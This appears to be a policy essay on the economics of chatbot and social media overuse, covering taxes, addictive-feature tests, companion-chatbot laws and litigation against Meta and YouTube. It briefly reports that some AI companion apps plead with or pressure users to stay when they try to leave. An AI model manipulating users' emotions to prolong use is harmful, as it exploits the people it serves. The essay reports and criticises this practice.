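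**Stopping.** If researchers test for harm ten times during a trial at the usual 5% threshold, they will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. The company should therefore test for harm only once before the end, at six weeks, and stop a group early only if a harm exceeds 2.80 standard errors. The threshold for the final test is then 1.98. Anyone in distress can have the old version back on the day they ask. A fall in use isn't a reason to stop, because the limits are meant to reduce use. If the company can't afford to let the trial run past a certain loss of revenue, it should publish that figure too, and let outside researchers hold the data until the 12 weeks are over.

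## Public policy for overuse

Everything in that test plan is voluntary. A company that would rather not know whether people overuse its chatbot can skip the trial, and a government then has to decide whether to make it act. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. People use the product more than they would choose to without self-control problems or mistakes.
2. The excess does them substantial harm.
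3. Companies won't correct it by themselves.
4. The proposed measure does more good than harm.

There is good evidence that people overuse social media. In the 2020 experiment, self-control problems accounted for an estimated 48 minutes of use a day, which fits the participants' own complaints. In their June 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that more than half felt they used their phones too much, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. The harm to an average adult is modest, at about 22 cents a day, but it adds up to billions of dollars a year across the United States. The harm is also uneven, since self-control problems add more than an hour a day for 32% of participants and less than ten minutes for 22%.

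Some people probably overuse AI, but nobody has measured how much. The evidence comes mainly from posts by people who say they can't stop and from chess students who kept asking for help they thought was bad for them. Nobody has estimated the monetary value of the harm either. The French and ChatGPT trials suggest that AI use can make people lonelier, but they don't show how much of that loneliness comes from use beyond what people would choose.

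Social media companies have had years to correct overuse and have done little. People can immediately override most built-in time limits, including Apple's and Google's, and many of these limits are hard to find in the settings. Allcott and colleagues add that a social network is worth more to each user when more people are on it. A few large platforms therefore hold most users' attention, and they may face little competitive pressure to do what is good for those users.

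A chatbot works just as well if nobody the user knows uses it, so users can easily switch to a better one. But this may not protect someone who chooses late at night, when they may prefer the app that is hardest to leave. AI companies have a mixed record so far. Some have added break reminders or stopped open-ended chats with minors, while several companion apps pressure users to stay when they try to say goodbye.

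This is enough to justify substantial intervention on social media, at least for people who want help cutting down. For AI, it justifies measures that would do little harm if the worry turned out to be exaggerated.

### A tax on each hour

When people ignore a harm, economists usually recommend a tax equal to its dollar value. If Omar ignores $1 of tiredness for each hour of history chat, a tax of $1 an hour makes him stop after an hour and a half, which is best for him. But a government has to charge everyone the same rate, and people ignore different amounts of harm.

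Suppose person *i* ignores a cost of *γ<sub>i</sub>* dollars an hour and uses the product *s<sub>i</sub>* hours less for each dollar of tax. With a tax of *t* dollars an hour, the loss triangle for that person becomes

*½ s<sub>i</sub>(γ<sub>i</sub> − t)²*

The person loses out if the tax is too low, because they still overuse the product, and also if it is too high, because they give up time that was worth having. The rate that makes the total loss as small as possible is

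*t = (s<sub>1</sub>γ<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>γ<sub>2</sub> + …) ÷ (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + …)*

This is the average internality, weighted by how much each person's use responds to price. Someone who would chat for two hours whatever the price gets no weight, because the tax can't change their use.

Suppose everyone acts as if chat were worth 4 − 2*x* dollars an hour, as Omar does, but half of them ignore a cost of $2 an hour and the other half ignore no cost. Because they all respond equally to price, the best rate is $1 an hour. At that rate, everyone stops after an hour and a half, which is half an hour too long for the first group and half an hour too short for the second.

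| Daily loss per person | No tax | $1 tax on everyone | A tool that moves only the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ignore $2 an hour | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0 |
| People who ignore nothing | $0 | $0.25 | $0 |
| Average | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0 |

So the best tax removes only half of the loss. An optional time limit could remove all of it if the first group knew how much they were ignoring and chose the limit, while the second group declined it.

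The tax is less effective if the people who need it respond less to it. If the first group cut their use by only 15 minutes for each dollar of tax, while the second group still cut theirs by 30, the best rate would fall to about 67 cents, and the tax would remove only a third of the loss.

These figures also assume that the government refunds the tax. Each person in the table pays $1.50 a day. With an equal refund, people in the first group end up 75 cents a day better off than before the tax, and people in the second group end up 25 cents worse off. Without a refund, both groups lose. A tax on social media would also be large relative to the loss it prevents. The 2020 experiment put the average temptation at about $1.09 an hour, so someone who used the apps for two hours a day would pay $2.18 in tax to avoid an average loss of 22 cents.

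A more basic problem is that free products have no price to tax, so the government would have to meter everyone's minutes and bill them. Subscriptions have a price, but once Omar has paid for the month, another hour costs him nothing. He acts as if the chatbot were worth $120 a month, so adding $20 to his subscription wouldn't shorten his evening sessions. Adding $130 would make him cancel, and he would lose something worth $60 a month to him even after accounting for the tiredness.

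A government could instead tax the company for each hour of use. If the chatbot stayed free, users would pay nothing extra, but the company would have less reason to prolong sessions, including those that benefit the user, such as a second hour of Spanish practice. The tax would also need a different unit for each kind of product, because a coding agent working alone overnight doesn't take up anyone's time.

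### Harm to other people

Everything so far has concerned internalities. Use can also affect other people, and those effects justify policy even to someone who thinks adults should be free to make their own mistakes. If each hour of use also costs other people 50 cents, the best tax is 50 cents an hour higher.

Social media seems to have an unusual effect of this kind, in that some people's use makes life worse for those who abstain. Suppose a student, Ana, would be $5 a week better off if TikTok didn't exist. But everyone in her class uses it, and if she alone left, missing jokes and invitations would make her another $10 a week worse off. If a researcher asks how much money she would need to leave by herself, she says $10 a week. The usual method counts this as a consumer surplus of $10 a week, even though she is $5 a week worse off than if TikTok didn't exist.

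Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap. In their experiments with college students, summarised by Allcott and colleagues, social media benefited users by the standard measure but left them worse off once the effects on non-users were included. A time limit wouldn't help Ana, because she already uses TikTok as much as makes sense for her while her classmates use it. People have to leave such a trap together. Wait Until 8th, a pledge among American parents not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

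The two kinds of harm can also reinforce each other. If Ana's friend stays on the app longer than he means to, he gives her more reason to use it. Her own habit then grows, and she draws in someone else. Allcott and colleagues left this effect out of their model.

Companion chatbots don't seem to create the same trap. Nobody is left out socially for not having an AI companion, and the stigma around companions discourages people from using them. The trap is more plausible in two other cases. Students who do their own maths problems may get lower marks than classmates who paste theirs into an assistant, so each of them may use it even though all would learn more if none did. And when a woman asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning her sister, her sister misses out on the call too. If enough people do this, anyone who would rather ring a friend will find fewer friends in the habit of answering.

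No one seems to have tested either idea. A researcher could use the method from studies of social media, asking students how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month on their own, and how much if everyone on their course gave it up too. If the second amount were much lower, or if students would pay for everyone to stop, they would be in a trap.

### When a feature is addictive

Lawmakers often want to ban addictive features and leave the rest of a product alone. They can use Allcott and colleagues' distinction to test whether a feature is addictive, meaning that users would reject it in advance even though they use it in the moment.

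A regulator could test a feature by offering a random sample of users the chance to switch it off for the following week. The choice would be binding and involve a small sum of money, so that people took it seriously. A feature would fail if it lengthened use and people would give up money to remove it. An AI companion's protests when its user says goodnight would probably fail, while a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations would probably pass. Users might be evenly split on a warm manner.

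A ban is hard to justify when a feature helps some users and harms others. Suppose a chatbot ends every answer with a tempting question. For 70% of users, this is worth 10 cents a day because it leads them to things they are glad to know. The other 30% spend time they regret, a harm equivalent to 20 cents a day. Averaged over all users, banning the question would prevent 6 cents of harm a day but remove 7 cents of benefit, so it would do slightly more harm than good. A switch that users set in advance could prevent the harm and keep the benefit.

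The test can also mislead. It relies on people predicting their own behavior, and a naive user who expects to ignore the tempting question will see no reason to turn it off. Teenagers may not have settled views about how they want to spend their time, as Allcott and colleagues note, so their advance choices are weaker evidence. A user may also reject a feature because it is ugly. The regulator should therefore also check whether people who lost the feature by lottery, rather than by choice, spend less time than before and are glad of it. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the distinction to inform litigation and policy, but courts and legislatures have already acted without it.

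### Comparing the other instruments

| Instrument | Whom it targets | Evidence | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit tools that companies must offer and prompt people to set | People who know they overuse the product | Good for adults on social media, none for chatbots | Misses naive users, and some switch to a rival |
| Default limits that people can change | Also reaches people who never open a settings menu | Defaults change settings a great deal, but their effect on welfare is unknown | Interrupts people who are content with their use |
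| Bans on design features | Everyone who uses the feature | Thin, because so few features have faced a proper test | Takes the feature from people who benefit from it |
| Age limits | Everyone below the age | Unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use | Age checks, lost benefits and moves to less regulated services |
| Liability | Companies, after someone has suffered harm | Juries will award damages, but the effect on design is uncertain | Companies may drop useful features to be safe |
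| Access to data for researchers | No user directly | Would improve the evidence for everything above | Risks to privacy |

Users differ widely, which favours the tools at the top of the table. Allcott and colleagues reach the same conclusion about social media, because a tool lets people choose how much help they get, while a uniform measure applies equally to the 22% who barely overuse social media and the 32% who lose an hour a day to it. They suggest that governments could require companies to prompt users regularly to consider a limit, or to start them with a default limit that they can change or remove. Only requiring companies to offer the tool would do much less, since most platforms already have one that hardly anybody uses.

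Age limits are the least targeted policy in wide use. Australia's 2024 law bars under-16s from major social media platforms. New York's SAFE for Kids Act is narrower and forbids platforms from showing under-18s algorithmically selected feeds without a parent's consent. School phone rules are narrower still, because they cover only part of the day. Allcott and colleagues count at least 37 states with such rules in May 2026, and cite a growing number of studies in which restrictions improved students' well-being, academic results or both.

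For adults who use chatbots, the best first steps are probably to require companies to offer a guided way to set limits and to give independent researchers access to data. Both would be worth having even if overuse turned out to be rare. A company could meet the data requirement by letting outside researchers run an experiment with usage limits on its product and publish the result. This would also provide an estimate, now missing, of how much chatbot use comes from self-control problems.

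### What chatbot laws require

The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, an October 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. This is the law's only provision on overuse. Operators must also tell these minors that they are talking to an AI, and must have a protocol for responding to any user who mentions suicide or self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must give the state an annual count of crisis referrals.

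Two rules in earlier versions of the bill dealt with overuse much more directly, but neither is in the enacted text. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described would have required reasonable steps against strategies that maximise engagement by manipulating users' emotions, which would have covered the companions that plead with people to stay.

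The reminder that survived will reach few people. Joan wouldn't see it, because she is an adult and her sessions last an hour. A 15-year-old who opened the app forty times a day for five minutes each time wouldn't see it either. Its effect on those who do see it is unknown.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a notice every three hours for users of all ages, but the notice says only that they aren't communicating with a human. This protects people from being deceived but does little about overuse. Some teenagers have described guilt or grief over companions they knew were artificial. The law's other main requirement is a protocol for suicidal users.

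China's internet regulator went much further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft requires a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also forbids companies to obstruct users who want to leave an emotional companion, or to design services with the aim of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. The rule on leaving is the most practical, because an inspector could check it by staging a few hundred goodbyes. The rule on aims is harder to enforce, because a company can build a companion that encourages dependence without intending to. The draft also tells companies to assess how dependent their users are and to step in when they find addiction. Companies would have to study users' private conversations to do this, and if addiction is rare, most of the interventions would reach people who are not addicted.

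The European Union's most relevant action so far concerns a social media app, TikTok. In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The company can answer this accusation before any ruling. The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law and is meant to cover addictive design and other problems, such as deceptive interfaces and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Depending on its wording, the act could apply to chatbots as well as feeds.

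### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

American courts have moved faster than legislatures. In K.G.M. v. Meta, a 20-year-old woman argued that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million of it against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

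Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online companies from liability for what other people post. The plaintiff's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In June the trial judge upheld the verdict, ruling that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred claims about such features, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within a week (Fortune, 2026). As of early December, no appeals court seems to have ruled.

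The verdict doesn't establish overuse in the economists' sense, because a jury can find negligence and harm without deciding how much of her use the plaintiff would have rejected in advance. The claim was partly that the companies had failed to warn users of the risks. A company could address that part with a warning, which might help people who misjudge the harm but would do little for people who already know about it and can't stop. Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That is too strong as a general claim, because a randomised trial can measure one app's average effect. But the jury was considering one woman, and nobody can observe how she would have fared if she had never opened Instagram.

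The case could influence thousands of similar ones, some of which companies have since settled. Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff in late October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap then settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection, which ended the second Los Angeles test trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Settlements compensate the people who sued but do not determine which features a company may lawfully use.

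The argument over Section 230 may matter less for chatbots. When a companion app sends a message urging the user to stay, the company's own model generated it, so it is harder for the company to call the message someone else's content. Companies could still argue that the First Amendment protects such messages.

### The settlement with the states

The largest change to product design came from a lawsuit in which American states accused Meta of building features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. Eight days into the trial, on 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to settle for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. The settlement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it.

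The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out default limits for under-18s that only a parent can lift. Teenagers get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limits will tighten to one hour a day and no access between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) lists further measures against overuse, including pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes in total, and prompts that offer to turn off autoplay and personalised feeds.

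| Measure | Provisions on overuse | Provisions on other harms |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Three-hourly break reminder for known minors | Disclosure that the companion is an AI, suicide protocol |
| New York's AI companion law | None directly | Notice that the companion isn't human, suicide protocol |
| China's draft rules | Pause reminder after two hours, free exit, no design for dependence | Rules on harmful content and emergencies |
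| EU's preliminary finding on TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, recommendations | None |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Daily limit, night block, pauses, silenced notifications | Surgery filters, contact from adults |

The clause about rivals is the best evidence that companies find it hard to act alone. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram may open TikTok instead, as adults in the 2020 experiment switched to other apps. Meta has an obvious interest in binding its competitors too, and according to the Daily Journal it has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures. Unlike a settlement with one company, a law could apply the same limit to all of them.

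Teenagers don't choose these limits, so the limits aren't commitment devices. The same two-hour default applies to a 13-year-old who can't stop scrolling and a 17-year-old who runs a school club on Instagram, unless a parent makes an exception. Parents who are too busy or unsure to change the setting will leave it alone whether or not it suits their child.

Nobody knows yet whether the limits will improve teenagers' sleep or mood, but the settlement offers an unusually good chance to find out. It creates an independent research foundation, and Meta says it will supply data from users who consent, according to CyberInsider. The daily limit and night block are initially binding for five years, so the results could inform what replaces them. Meta also has several months to introduce the protections. If Meta introduced them to randomly chosen groups of teenagers a few weeks apart, researchers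 could compare those who had the limits with those still waiting, and measure how much time moved to other apps and to chatbots.
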